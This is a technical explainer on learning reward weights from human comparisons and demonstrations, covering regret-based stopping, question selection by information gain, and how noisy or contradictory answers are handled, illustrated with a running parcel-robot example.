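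The 2011 loop used a more realistic task, a simulated system that prompts a person with dementia through the steps of washing their hands. The designer doesn't know how a caregiver would weigh finishing the task against delays and intrusive prompts, so there are 12 unknown reward parameters. The learner started with fewer than 5% of the candidate policies on its list. The guaranteed limit on regret fell to 20% of its initial level after about 12 questions, and the learner found the optimal policy after about 60. If the learner didn't update its list between questions, the limit stopped falling at about 18%, because a policy missing from the list might still have been better. Regan and Boutilier assumed that each answer took ten seconds, which gave the computer time to update the list.

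### Stopping when the weights are accurate

Some methods stop when the consistent set itself is small. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) ends its questions when the set of possible utilities reaches a prescribed size. This also limits regret. Suppose the learner uses weights w, whose best policy is π, while the true weights are w* and the true best policy is π*. Then

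w*·(μ(π*) − μ(π)) ≤ (w* − w)·(μ(π*) − μ(π)) ≤ |w* − w| × |μ(π*) − μ(π)|,

where the bars stand for Euclidean length. The first step holds because π is at least as good as π* under w. The two most distant points in the robot's consistent set are 0.274 apart, and the feature expectations of D and E are 3.16 apart, so confusing D with E can cost at most 0.87. The real worst case is 0.6.

Low regret doesn't require accurate weights. Before the engineer added E, D's maximum regret was zero even though the battery weight was very uncertain. Stopping based on regret therefore takes fewer questions, but the guarantee covers only the policies the learner considered. If the options are likely to change, accurate weights are worth the extra questions.

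The outcomes a transplant policy can achieve change with the supply of donors, the patients and clinical practice. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people to compare hypothetical outcomes for the whole system, covering matters such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after a transplant. They aimed to learn weights that would work for any future set of policies.

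Their method first shrinks the set of possible weights as fast as it can. This works well in practice, but it doesn't guarantee in advance how many questions a given accuracy will take, and the accuracy reached can be determined only by measuring the remaining set. A slower second phase does provide a guarantee. For d objectives and an accuracy of ε, its expected number of questions grows at most in proportion to d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)), if all the answers are exact. Any method needs at least some constant multiple of d log(1/ε) questions. Participants in the study answered about 40 questions each.

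All these rules depend on the true weights staying in the consistent set, and one wrong answer can remove them. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, base their stopping rule on probability instead. Their evaluator says how many times better one alternative is than another, with random error. For each rival to the current favourite, the program calculates the probability that the rival is better by more than a tolerated amount. It adds up these probabilities, which gives an upper bound on the chance that at least one rival is that much better, and stops asking when the sum is low enough.

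In simulations that allowed a 5% loss and a 10% risk of exceeding it, this rule saved between 11% and 36% of the additional comparisons. Among the runs it stopped, at most 9.5% exceeded the tolerated loss. These figures may not hold if real errors differ from the assumed ones. Allowing a small loss is still useful, because proving which of two nearly equal alternatives is better can take many questions and gain almost nothing.

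### Demonstrators who fall short

Demonstrations can also shrink the set of possible rewards, even if nobody demonstrates the best policy. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, the designer limits how far each demonstrator can fall short of the best policy, and the learner keeps only the rewards consistent with those limits. Adding a demonstrator can therefore never enlarge the set.

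The paper proves that a new demonstrator rules out some rewards exactly when the demonstrator's regret limit is smaller than the maximum regret of their policy over the current set of rewards.

Suppose somebody operates the parcel robot by following A, and the designer knows that this person is within 0.1 of the best. The demonstration then rules out any weights under which A's regret exceeds 0.1. Some of the consistent weights must go, because A's maximum regret over them is 0.714. For instance, (0.6, 0.4, 0) is excluded because E would beat A by 0.6 there. D's maximum regret falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and E's from 0.185 to 0.146, so D is now the safer of the two. The demonstration has moved the learner towards the right policy, even though A is a worse one.

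The limit has to be true, however. A actually falls short by 0.1, so if the designer had declared 0.05, the learner would have excluded the true weights. Other weights would have remained in the set, so no contradiction would have revealed the mistake. The paper's guarantees all assume that the declared limits don't exclude any of the rewards the learner is trying to recover.

It also gives a simpler test that doesn't require calculating a maximum regret. Suppose earlier demonstrators visited N different pairs of a state and an action, and the new one spends a fraction α of the time on other pairs. If the new demonstrator's limit is below α/N, the set must shrink. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal under a reward that gives 1/N for each pair already visited and nothing elsewhere, but the new one loses α/N. That loss is over the new limit, so the set can no longer include this reward. With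 100 visited pairs and α = 0.2, the limit would have to be below 0.002. This is less strict than it looks, because the paper scales the rewards to sum to 1 over all pairs, which makes each of them small. A demonstrator who fails the test may still shrink the set.

Two further theorems limit the maximum regret of the truly optimal policy over the rewards that remain. One says that it is at most

(distance from the optimal policy's visit frequencies) + (average declared limit)

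for any mixture of the demonstrators, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences. If some mixture comes within 0.05 of the optimal frequencies and its average limit is 0.02, the maximum regret is at most 0.07.

The other theorem doesn't need any demonstrator, or mixture of demonstrators, to be close to optimal. Instead, it has two conditions for every wrong reward under which the optimal policy would lose more than δ. First, there must be a reward that makes the optimal policy optimal and also puts some demonstrator within δ of their declared limit. Second, moving from that reward towards the wrong one must increase the optimal policy's value by more than the demonstrator's. This pushes the demonstrator over the limit, so the learner can exclude the wrong reward. If both conditions hold for every such wrong reward, the maximum regret is at most δ. Demonstrators with different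 skills can therefore be enough together, as long as each limit is fairly tight.

The experiments fit both theorems. In the grid with 20 shortcuts, demonstrators who each knew one shortcut had already been enough to learn a good reward. Another experiment in that grid used demonstrators of increasing skill. The first knew one shortcut, the second knew two, and so on up to the twentieth, who was optimal. The optimal policy's regret under the learned reward fell from 0.428 with one demonstrator to 0.002 with all 20. With the standard method, which fits one reward to all the data, it fell only from 0.594 to 0.330.

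A test with a small language model used arithmetic problems that required up to five kinds of calculation, and each demonstrator could do only one kind correctly. The learned model ranked a fully correct response above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The standard method averaged 32%, below the 50% that a constant reward would get. The test only compared prepared responses, so it doesn't show how well a model trained on the reward would do the arithmetic.

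### Rewards that almost fit

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) argue in *Reward Compatibility* that an expert's feasible reward set is a poor target because its boundary is sharp. In their example, an expert who could have a muffin, a cake or soup chooses the muffin. One reward function gives the muffin 0.99 and the cake 1, while another gives the muffin 0 and the cake 1. The feasible set excludes both because neither makes the muffin the best choice, although the first is almost right. For the parcel robot, the weights (0.5, 0.34, 0.16) fit all three answers but lie outside D's feasible set because E beats D by 0.02. They are excluded just as (0.6, 0.4, 0) is, although E wins by 0.6 under those weights.

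The sharp boundary also makes the set hard to learn from recorded behaviour. For example, a one-step task might have a million states, two actions and a single feature, which is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. If the expert takes the first action in every state, any non-negative weight explains the behaviour, but if the expert takes the second action in just one state, only a weight of zero does. A learner that hasn't seen the expert in every state can't tell which set is correct. Lazzati and colleagues use this example to prove that the number of observations must grow with the number of states, even when the reward is linear in known features.

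They measure the expert's regret under a reward instead of asking whether the reward makes the expert optimal. In the muffin example, the regret is 0.01 for the first reward and 1 for the second. The learner accepts a reward if the expert's regret is below a threshold set by the designer. Their algorithm estimates the expert's average return from the recorded runs, explores the environment to find the best return possible under the reward, and subtracts the first from the second. If the transitions are also linear in the features, the number of runs it needs depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. Estimation errors can cause it to misclassify only rewards close to the threshold.

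This makes precise the rule of stopping when the expert's policy is "nearly" optimal for every consistent weight vector. The expert's maximum regret over the consistent set must be below the threshold. However, this rule is safe only for a learner that then follows the expert's policy. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the soup and 0 for the cake also gives the expert a regret of only 0.01, but a learner that optimised it would choose the soup. The expert may hate soup, and their choice of the muffin doesn't show how much. A learner that will use its own policy has to check that policy's maximum regret instead.

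## Choosing the next comparison

The parcel robot's five policies form ten pairs, and the evaluator has already compared three of them. Five of the other seven comparisons would add no information, because all the consistent weights give the same answer. For instance, the evaluator preferred A to B and B to C, so A must also beat C. Comparing E with A is only slightly more useful, since A is better under 5% of the consistent weights. Comparing D with E is the most useful, since it splits those weights about 30 to 70. Under the true weights, the evaluator picks D. D is then at least as good as every other policy under all the remaining weights, so the learner can stop.

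### The value of one answer

Information theory measures what an answer tells the learner in bits. If the learner gave an answer probability p, that answer carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a surprising answer carries more than an expected one. Averaged over both possible answers, a question is worth

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

This is at most one bit, and equals one bit only when p = ½. If all the consistent weights are equally likely and the evaluator never makes a mistake, comparing D with E gives 0.89 bits and comparing E with A gives 0.27. A question drawn at random from the remaining seven gives 0.17 bits on average.

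A single answer can give more than one bit of information. When the evaluator preferred D to A, that answer ruled out 86% of the weights left after the first two answers, which is 2.8 bits. But the learner can't rely on getting such an unlikely answer, so the best it can do is look for questions that split the remaining weights evenly. Ten perfectly even splits would leave less than a thousandth of the weights.

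### Cutting through the centre

Shi and Knox look for even splits directly. Their learner repeats these steps:

1. Find a centre of the set of consistent weights.
2. Choose a plane that passes through the origin and this centre.
3. Invent two lists of feature totals whose difference vector is perpendicular to the plane.
4. Ask which list is better, add the answer as a constraint, and return to step 1.

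One possible centre is the analytic centre, the point that maximises the product of the margins by which it satisfies the constraints. For the parcel robot, this is about (0.510, 0.353, 0.137). There, one unit of speed is worth as much as 3.7 units of battery, so the learner could ask whether (5, 5, 8.7) would be better than D's totals, (6, 5, 5). This question splits the consistent weights 46 to 54, so the answer gives almost exactly one bit of information. The evaluator would accept the trade, which increases the reward by 0.24 under the true weights.

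The other option is the volumetric centre, the point around which a particular ellipsoid inside the set is largest. Shi and Knox recommend the analytic centre for most problems because they expect those problems to have few features. They recommend the volumetric centre when each question is very expensive, because using it removes more volume per question.

With either centre, the number of questions is O(n log κ), where n is the number of weights and κ = nR/ε. R is the radius of the box that contains all the weights at the start, and ε is the error the designer will tolerate. With three weights, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, κ is 300 and n log κ is about 17, using natural logarithms. Reducing ε to 0.001 raises n log κ to about 24. With 12 weights and ε = 0.01, it is about 85. The O( ) notation omits a constant factor, so these figures show how the number of questions grows but not how many a designer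 should plan for.

The count comes from older theorems in optimisation, which limit how much volume can remain after each cut. A small volume doesn't guarantee accurate weights, because a long, thin region can have almost no volume and still leave one weight very uncertain.

Shi and Knox also assume that every answer is correct. The learner chooses each question so that its plane passes through the middle of the remaining set, so some weights survive whichever answer comes back. The constraints can therefore never conflict, which Shi and Knox count as an advantage, but they would be just as consistent if the evaluator answered by tossing a coin. One wrong answer removes the true weights permanently, and no later contradiction can reveal the mistake.

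People are also likely to get these questions wrong. The two options are exactly equal under the weights at the centre of the set, so as the set shrinks around the true weights, the evaluator has to choose between options that are closer and closer in value. The learner can partly compensate by multiplying the difference vector by a larger number, which widens the gap in value without changing the constraint. Shi and Knox leave this multiplier free so that the designer can choose totals that mean something to the evaluator.

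Widening the gap can push the options further from anything the robot could do. No policy produces the (5, 5, 8.7) in the example. Even by mixing its five policies, the robot can reach a speed of only about 3.3 with a battery total of 8.7. Shi and Knox report no experiments with this method, on people or in simulation.

### Expected volume removed

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) had used a similar idea with trajectories that a car could drive. Its learner gives each weight vector a probability instead of keeping it or ruling it out. After an answer, the learner multiplies each probability by the chance that an evaluator with those weights would have given that answer. The Bradley–Terry model can be used to calculate this chance. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed.

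Let p be the chance that the evaluator picks the first option, averaged over the learner's current beliefs. Picking the first option removes a volume of 1 − p, and picking the second removes p, so the expected volume removed is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

The learner asks the question with the highest score. If the evaluator is always right, D against E scores 2 × 0.305 × 0.695, or 0.42. In practice, the learner estimates p by averaging over a sample of weight vectors, which takes little time for each pair. Most of the time goes into searching through the possible pairs.

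Sadigh and colleagues tested their method in a driving simulator, where it reached the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't compute new trajectories for them. They also proved a limit on the number of questions the method needs, and tried it with real people.

However, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a question showing the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score. Because the options are identical, each answer has probability ½ whatever the weights are, so the score is 0.50. The parcel robot's learner would therefore choose to compare D with itself rather than with E. Either answer halves the probability of every weight vector, which counts as removing half the volume, but rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 returns them to their previous values.

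Bıyık and colleagues conclude that volume removal works only because its search is imperfect. The search usually misses the highest-scoring pair and stops at another that scores better than its neighbours and happens to be informative. This doesn't always happen, and Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues found in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that volume removal often got stuck.

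Even when the trajectories differ, the formula gives the same score to two kinds of question where p is close to ½. In the first, the learner is unsure because different weights lead to different answers, so the question is useful. In the second, the evaluator would find the options almost equal under any plausible weights, so the answer is close to a coin toss.

### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed subtracting the evaluator's uncertainty from the learner's:

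information gain = H(p) − average of H(P(first option | w)) over the weights w

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the weights. A question scores well if the learner can't predict the answer but the evaluator can give it confidently.

The table gives scores for the robot's questions with three evaluators. One is always right. Another follows the Bradley–Terry model with all the values multiplied by 10, so under the true weights this evaluator prefers D to E 73% of the time. The last follows the model with the original values and prefers D only 52% of the time.

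| Question and evaluator | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| D against E, always right | 0.42 | 0.89 bits |
| D against E, values × 10 | 0.43 | 0.30 bits |
| D against E, values as they are | 0.50 | 0.01 bits |
| D against D, any evaluator | 0.50 | 0 bits |

The volume removed goes up as the answers become less reliable, while the information gain falls almost to nothing.

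Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that needs to learn how fast to reach for a plate, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal leads the robot to ask people to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which divides the range in half, but no one could answer reliably. If people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, a choice between 2 and 8 also divides the range at 5, and most people could answer it easily.

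Computing information gain takes about as long as computing volume removal, because both use the same sampled weights and predicted answers. In the user study, people found the information-gain questions easier, and the robot learned faster. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two rules again with simulated users in four environments and real users in three, one with a physical robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule. Learning was significantly faster with information gain in all cases, and there were fewer wrong answers, especially among the early questions. Both rules choose their questions actively, so this comparison doesn't show how much better either is than asking random questions.

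The designer can also subtract a penalty from the information gain, such as one for the time that an answer takes. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the learner should stop when no question's expected information gain exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, D against E is worth asking for the first two evaluators in the table but not for the third.

Both rules pick the best single question without planning the ones that follow, because finding the best sequence is NP-hard. Bıyık and colleagues originally stated that, under information gain, this shortcut comes close to the best sequence. But *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) reports that Bıyık and others acknowledged in a later paper that no such guarantee is known.

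### Questions that settle the choice of policy

A question can be very informative about the weights without helping the learner much to choose a policy. Asking whether the evaluator would accept the invented trade of one unit of speed for 3.7 of battery gives a full bit of information about the weights, but only 0.45 bits about whether D or E is better. If the evaluator accepts the trade, E is still better than D under about a third of the remaining weights. Asking the evaluator to compare D with E gives slightly less information about the weights, 0.89 bits, but all of it is about which of the two policies is better.

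Lindner and colleagues considered maximising the information gain about which policy is best. They gave two reasons against it: the learner would need a probability for every possible policy, and it would waste questions on separating policies that were nearly equal. Their learner instead repeats these steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from its current beliefs and find the best policy for each.
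2. Among these policies, pick the two whose difference in value is the most uncertain.
3. Ask the question with the largest information gain about that difference.

The question can be about the rewards for particular items instead of a comparison of the two policies. In one example, a robot that collects food has two plausible routes. Both pass the cherry and miss the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. Learning every reward would require asking about all four.

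The last step considers how much the policies differ in value as well as which is better, so it can still miss the question that would settle which is better. If the parcel robot could ask about invented totals, this rule would score the 3.7-unit trade at 0.98 bits and the comparison of D with E at 0.89, because the answer about the trade would give slightly more information about how far apart D and E are in value.

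The most dramatic results came from two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The learner asked for ratings of short clips instead of comparisons. The table shows how much value the resulting policies lost after 20 questions:

| How the learner chose its questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
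| Information gain about the difference between policies | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing questions by information gain about the reward did no better here than choosing them at random, apparently because the questions covered the whole corridor, including places that no good policy had to deal with yet. Lindner and colleagues' learner started with clips near the starting point and moved on to clips farther away as its policy improved.

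The results with comparisons were less clear. In Sadigh and colleagues' driving simulator, the new rule was only slightly better than information gain about the weights. Lindner and colleagues also trained neural reward models with 1,400 comparisons for each of eight standard movement tasks. On average, their rule led to good policies faster than random questions did, but it did worse in a few tasks, including a running one. Simulated evaluators answered every question.

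It is also slow, because the learner has to keep finding new candidate policies. The corridor experiments took about 40 hours with this method and two or three with the simpler rules, while the neural ones took 80 hours instead of 20. The extra computing time may be worth it if the evaluator's time costs more than the computer's. Lindner and colleagues add that a reward learned this way for one environment might not work well in others.

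Another rule, from Wilde and colleagues, picks the two policies that would cause the most regret if the learner mistook the weights behind one for those behind the other, but it also needs an efficient way to find the best policy for any weights. Ellis and colleagues avoid this by letting the designer define when two reward functions are similar enough. For example, they might count as similar if they rank a set of trajectories the same way or predict the same answers to a set of questions. For each possible question, the learner computes how similar two reward functions drawn from its beliefs after the answer would be, averaged over the possible answers. It then asks the question with the highest average similarity.

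The trajectories in the definition can come from the place where the robot will work, even if the questions can't. In one test, the learner asked questions about one model of robot arm feeding a patient but needed a reward for a different model. In another, it learned about writing quality from posts on a pet owners' forum and applied the result to a philosophy forum. Ellis and colleagues' rule beat information gain in all three of their tests, by up to 85%. They simulated the answers, about 95% of which were correct, and didn't compare the rule with random questions.

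### Changing the environment

So far, the learner has chosen pairs of behaviours from a fixed environment. If a delivery robot's map has asphalt on every reasonable route, comparing those routes won't show how much the customer dislikes asphalt. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner create a hypothetical map, with gravel on one street and grass on another, and ask the customer to compare routes through it.

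Their method has two nested searches. The outer search proposes an environment, records how informative its best question is, and uses the results so far to choose the next one. The inner search finds that best question. It draws weight vectors from the learner's beliefs, keeps a few that differ widely, and works out the best trajectory for each. It then picks the pair of trajectories with the largest information gain. Katz and colleagues had built their pairs in a similar way to avoid odd-looking questions.

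Tung and colleagues tested this with ten simulated users in each of three settings. They measured the correlation between the true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values. The correlation reached 0.998 for a moon lander in varying wind, 0.979 for an arm carrying coffee over a cluttered table, and 0.906 for the delivery robot. A learner that stayed in one environment and showed variations on its current best policy stopped improving at about 0.6 after eight questions.

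Choosing environments at random usually gave worse results than searching for them, except with the delivery robot, where random trajectories in random environments were competitive. Those trajectories didn't have to reach the destination, so they covered a wider range of features, but people found them harder to interpret.

In a study with 25 people, each participant answered six questions per task for each of three methods. The table gives the median correlation with the true reward:

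| Method | Table | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Searched environments | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random trajectories in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Variations on the current best policy | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The participants also found the questions from CRED easier, with a median rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for the random trajectories and 5 for the variations. The difference in accuracy between 0.97 and 0.75 was not statistically significant, but the other differences were. Tung and colleagues had told the participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics. The second method used random trajectories but picked the most informative pairs of them, so CRED's advantage over completely random questions could be larger.

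The main drawback is computing time, since every environment the outer search tries requires a new inner search. The designer also needs a simulator that can change the environment and a feature list that still makes sense after the change.

### Neural reward models

Estimating information gain requires a sample of plausible reward functions. Drawing that sample is easy when the reward function has a dozen weights but very hard when it is a neural network with thousands of parameters. A common substitute is an ensemble, a handful of separately trained networks whose disagreements indicate where the reward is uncertain.

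Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, track the uncertainty in only 200 dimensions. To find these dimensions, they train the network on eight answers, record how its parameters change, and take the main directions of change. The learner keeps a best estimate within this smaller space and a measure of its uncertainty. It updates both after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The learner can then draw 100 plausible networks from the space and calculate the information gain for each possible question.

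Zhou and Biyik ran it on 12 simulated tasks that included walking, twirling a pen and navigating a maze. For each task, the learner could choose 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs of short clips. Between 5% and 15% of the simulated answers were wrong, depending on the task. They measured how well the learned reward predicted answers to new questions throughout learning, and repeated everything with 12 random seeds.

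Choosing the questions instead of asking random ones raised the new method's score by only 0.01, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.077). It raised an ensemble's score by 0.12, but the ensemble still scored 0.05 less than the new method. The new method therefore did better with random questions than the ensemble did with chosen ones. In this experiment, a better way of learning from the answers improved the score more than better questions did.

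It was also fast. A run took 12 minutes with chosen questions, about a fifth of the time for an ensemble, and 10 minutes with random ones. The most accurate rival, which reached about the same score, took 13 hours. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, the policies from all the methods with chosen questions performed similarly, so more accurate predictions didn't lead to better behaviour.

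Despite these results, random questions may not be good enough for a linear reward. A few questions that each split the possible rewards evenly can be enough to estimate a handful of weights. Choosing questions may help less with thousands of parameters, because 60 answers give at most 60 bits of information and random pairs of clips from varied behaviour may already cover most of what the learner needs.

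### Choosing from a pool or making new pairs

*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) compared two sources of questions for a controller that recalculates its plan at every step. The controller had to bring three masses connected by springs to rest. A formula served as the evaluator, selecting the trajectory that settled sooner or, if they tied, the one with the smaller maximum force.

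Both methods began with 20 answers to random questions and added 20 more. The first method chose from a pool of 280 existing pairs, using the score

(0.5 − |p − 0.5|) × (distance from earlier questions + distance between the two trajectories),

where p is the predicted chance that the evaluator prefers the first trajectory. The second distance is there because two nearly identical trajectories always have a p close to 0.5, the same problem that affects volume removal. El Hasnaouy and colleagues got poor results when they considered only the distance from earlier questions.

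The second method made new pairs. It picked a starting position far from those it had already used, ran the current controller from there, and compared the result with that of a controller chosen at random from the original ones and those it had learned earlier.

Both methods produced better controllers from 40 answers than random questions did from the same number. El Hasnaouy and colleagues also compared these controllers with one trained on all 300 available answers, using 200 new starting positions. The masses settled after an average of 8.5 steps with the pool method, 9.6 with new pairs, and 8.9 with the controller trained on 300 answers. The evaluator preferred the pool method's controller in 101 of the 200 cases and the new-pair method's in 98. In most of those 98 cases, settling times were tied and the new-pair controller won by using less force.

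On this problem, 40 well-chosen answers worked about as well as 300 unselected ones, and making new pairs offered little benefit. With a human evaluator, though, the learner would need to ask somewhat more questions. In each round, El Hasnaouy and colleagues trained two versions of the controller and kept the one with the shorter worst-case settling time. A person's criterion wouldn't be available as a formula, so the learner would have to ask which version was better, which would add as many as 20 comparisons.

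## When answers are wrong or contradict each other

The evaluator has preferred A to B, B to C and D to A, and the learner now asks about A and C. Under the true weights, A is worth 5.4 and C is worth 4.8, but the evaluator is distracted and picks C. This creates a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The difference vectors for these three answers are (3, −4, 1), (2, 1, −6) and (−5, 3, 5), which add up to zero, so the three gaps in value add up to zero whatever the weights are. If one gap is positive, another must be negative, which contradicts one of the answers. All three answers can therefore hold only if every gap is zero.

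The largest possible margin falls from 0.245 to 0, and the only weights left are (23, 20, 11)/54, or about (0.426, 0.370, 0.204), which give A, B and C the same value. One mistake has ruled out the true weights, yet a learner that measures its uncertainty by the size of the consistent set would register no uncertainty. D happens to be the best policy at the remaining weights too, so the mistake does not change the robot's choice.

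Many mistakes cause no contradiction. If the evaluator had compared D with E and wrongly picked E, about 70% of the consistent weights would have remained, but the true weights would have been ruled out. E is at least as good as every other policy under all the remaining weights, so the learner would stop and report a maximum regret of zero, although its actual regret would be 0.1.

Answers can also conflict without forming a cycle. Suppose the evaluator preferred each of A, B and C to D. A robot that follows A on 40% of trips, B on 40% and C on 20% has feature expectations of (5.8, 4.2, 4.6), which are lower than D's on every feature. This mixture can't score higher than D under any non-negative weights, so A, B and C can't all score higher than D.

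### Allowing slack

A linear program can tolerate mistakes if each constraint comes with a slack variable, ξᵢ, which is the amount by which the weights may miss it:

minimise ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξₙ

subject to w·(μ(preferred) − μ(rejected)) ≥ m − ξᵢ for every answer i,

with every ξᵢ and every weight non-negative, and the weights summing to 1.

The designer chooses the required margin, m. With m = 0, the three-way tie needs no slack, so the program returns it without reporting a problem.

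With m = 0.1, the three gaps in the cycle still add up to zero, so the total slack must be at least 0.3. The tie and nearby weights for which none of the three gaps exceeds 0.1 reach this minimum. The true weights need 0.7, all of it for the wrong answer, because they put C 0.6 below A when the constraint requires it to be 0.1 above. Minimising total slack therefore selects weights that miss the three answers slightly over the true weights, which completely overrule one.

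The learner could instead minimise the number of answers it overrules, but this needs whole-number variables, which make the problem much harder to solve. It also doesn't identify the mistake here, because dropping any one of the three answers breaks the cycle. Without "C over A", D is the best of the original four policies. Without "A over B", the learner could choose the weights (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), which make B the best, and without "B over C" it could choose (0.3, 0.25, 0.45), which make C the best. To find the mistake, the learner needs more answers or an assumption about which mistakes are likely.

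### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model makes such an assumption, which is that mistakes are more likely when the options are close in value. If A is worth g more than B, the evaluator picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−g)). Under the true weights, C is worth 0.6 less than A, so the evaluator mistakenly picks C with probability 1/(1 + e^0.6), or about 0.35.

The size of the weights now matters, because doubling them doubles every gap and makes the evaluator more reliable. If the weights have to sum to 1, the designer can multiply g by a reliability parameter, β. With β = 10, the chance of the same mistake is 0.0025.

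If the evaluator's mistakes are independent, the probability of all the answers is the product of their separate probabilities. Seen as a function of the weights, this product is called the likelihood. The true weights give the four answers probabilities of 0.622, 0.525, 0.525 and 0.354, so their likelihood is 0.061. Maximum likelihood chooses the weights with the largest product, or equivalently those that minimise

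Σ log(1 + exp(−gᵢ)),

where gᵢ is the gap in favour of the option that the evaluator picked in answer i. This function is convex, so standard software can find its minimum, but linear programming can't because the function is curved. Like slack, the penalty for a badly missed answer grows roughly in proportion to the size of the miss. Unlike slack, it never reaches zero, so the learner always gains something by widening a gap that already has the right sign.

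The table compares three sets of weights on the four answers, with m = 0.1 and β = 1:

| Weights | Answers contradicted | Total slack | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.061 |
| Three-way tie, (0.426, 0.370, 0.204) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.077 |
| Maximum likelihood, (0.37, 0.45, 0.18) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.082 |

Maximum likelihood ranks B above A instead of tying them, because this widens D's lead over A from 0.46 to 0.78. The ranking contradicts the correct answer that A is better than B.

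The method also needs a limit on β or on the size of the weights. The three answers other than the mistake are consistent, so their likelihood keeps rising towards 1 as the weights grow and never reaches a maximum. When the mistake is included, the likelihood rises towards ⅛ as the weights grow along the direction of the tie.

Bayesian updating, which Sadigh and colleagues' learner used, applies the same probabilities but never rules out a weight vector completely. A hard constraint based on the mistaken answer would permanently rule out the true weights. In the table, the best-fitting weights are only 1.3 times as likely as the true ones, so a Bayesian learner would still treat the true weights as plausible. Later answers can also offset the mistake. For example, the mistake shifts the odds by a factor of 1.8 away from the true weights and towards weights under which C beats A by 0.6, and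 a correct answer to the same question shifts them back.

The Bayesian learner needs only its average weight vector to choose a policy, because a policy's expected value is that vector times μ(π). Finding the average usually requires drawing many samples, which takes longer than solving a linear program.

Mistakes can even be useful, because their frequency shows how much better one option is. An evaluator who never errs reveals only which one is better. If an evaluator picks A over C in 65% of repeated trials, the reward gap is log(0.65/0.35)/β, or about 0.6 when β = 1, provided the model is right and β is known. Repetition corrects mistakes slowly, though, since at that error rate the majority of three answers is right only about 72% of the time.

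### Demonstrations and comparisons in one linear program

Kim and colleagues wanted to avoid assuming a particular model of mistakes. They use a linear program to search for a reward r(s, a) that makes an expert's recorded behaviour nearly optimal and agrees, within a tolerance, with an evaluator's comparisons.

The difficult part is writing "nearly optimal" as a set of linear constraints. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same best value. For the program that finds the best policy, the variables of the dual are the values V(s) of the states. If the transition probabilities and the expert's behaviour are known exactly, the combined problem is to find r and V such that

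V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a,

(1 − γ) Σ α(s) V(s) − Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) ≤ ε_g,

r·ψ(rejected) − r·ψ(preferred) ≤ ε_r for every comparison,

and −1 ≤ r(s, a) ≤ 1.

Here d(s, a) is the expert's discounted visit count, multiplied by 1 − γ so that the counts sum to 1. The vector ψ lists the discounted visits in a trajectory. The first line makes V(s) at least as large as the return of any policy that starts in s. The second therefore ensures that no policy beats the expert by more than ε_g. The unknowns r and V never multiply each other, so everything is linear.

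In practice the learner has only recorded runs, so Kim and colleagues estimate d and the transitions from them, weight the first line by how often the expert visited each state-action pair, and add a term for the estimation error. A reward of zero still satisfies every constraint if the tolerances aren't negative. They avoid this solution by choosing the reward with the largest gap between the expert and a poor policy, such as one that acts at random. If the designer builds r as a weighted sum of features, the program stays linear and its variables are the weights.

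The tolerance ε_r gives every answer the same allowance, unlike separate slack variables. A positive value permits mistakes, while a negative one requires a margin. To keep the parcel robot's true weights, ε_r would have to be at least 0.6, but this would also allow weights that miss each of the correct answers by 0.6, and A would be the best policy under some of those weights. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a large ε_r and reducing it until the set of rewards becomes trivial or empty. For the robot, this would end at ε_r = 0, with only the three-way tie left.

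### An example where maximum likelihood fails

Kim and colleagues give an example where maximum likelihood picks the wrong action even though every answer is correct. The example has one state and three actions. The evaluator always prefers action 3 to action 2, and action 2 to action 1. The data contain many comparisons of 1 with 2, a few of 2 with 3, and none of 1 with 3. The learner assumes the Bradley–Terry model and requires the three rewards to sum to zero and, as a vector, to have a Euclidean length of at most 1.

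Because of the length limit, a wider gap between actions 1 and 2 leaves less room for a gap between 2 and 3. Kim and colleagues prove that if the first pair appears more than 2e³ (about 40) times as often as the second, the learner gives action 2 the highest reward. Their proof uses a loose bound, and solving the problem exactly shows that a ratio of 4.4 is enough. A more cautious version of maximum likelihood, which penalises actions with little data, also picks action 2, because it penalises action 3 more.

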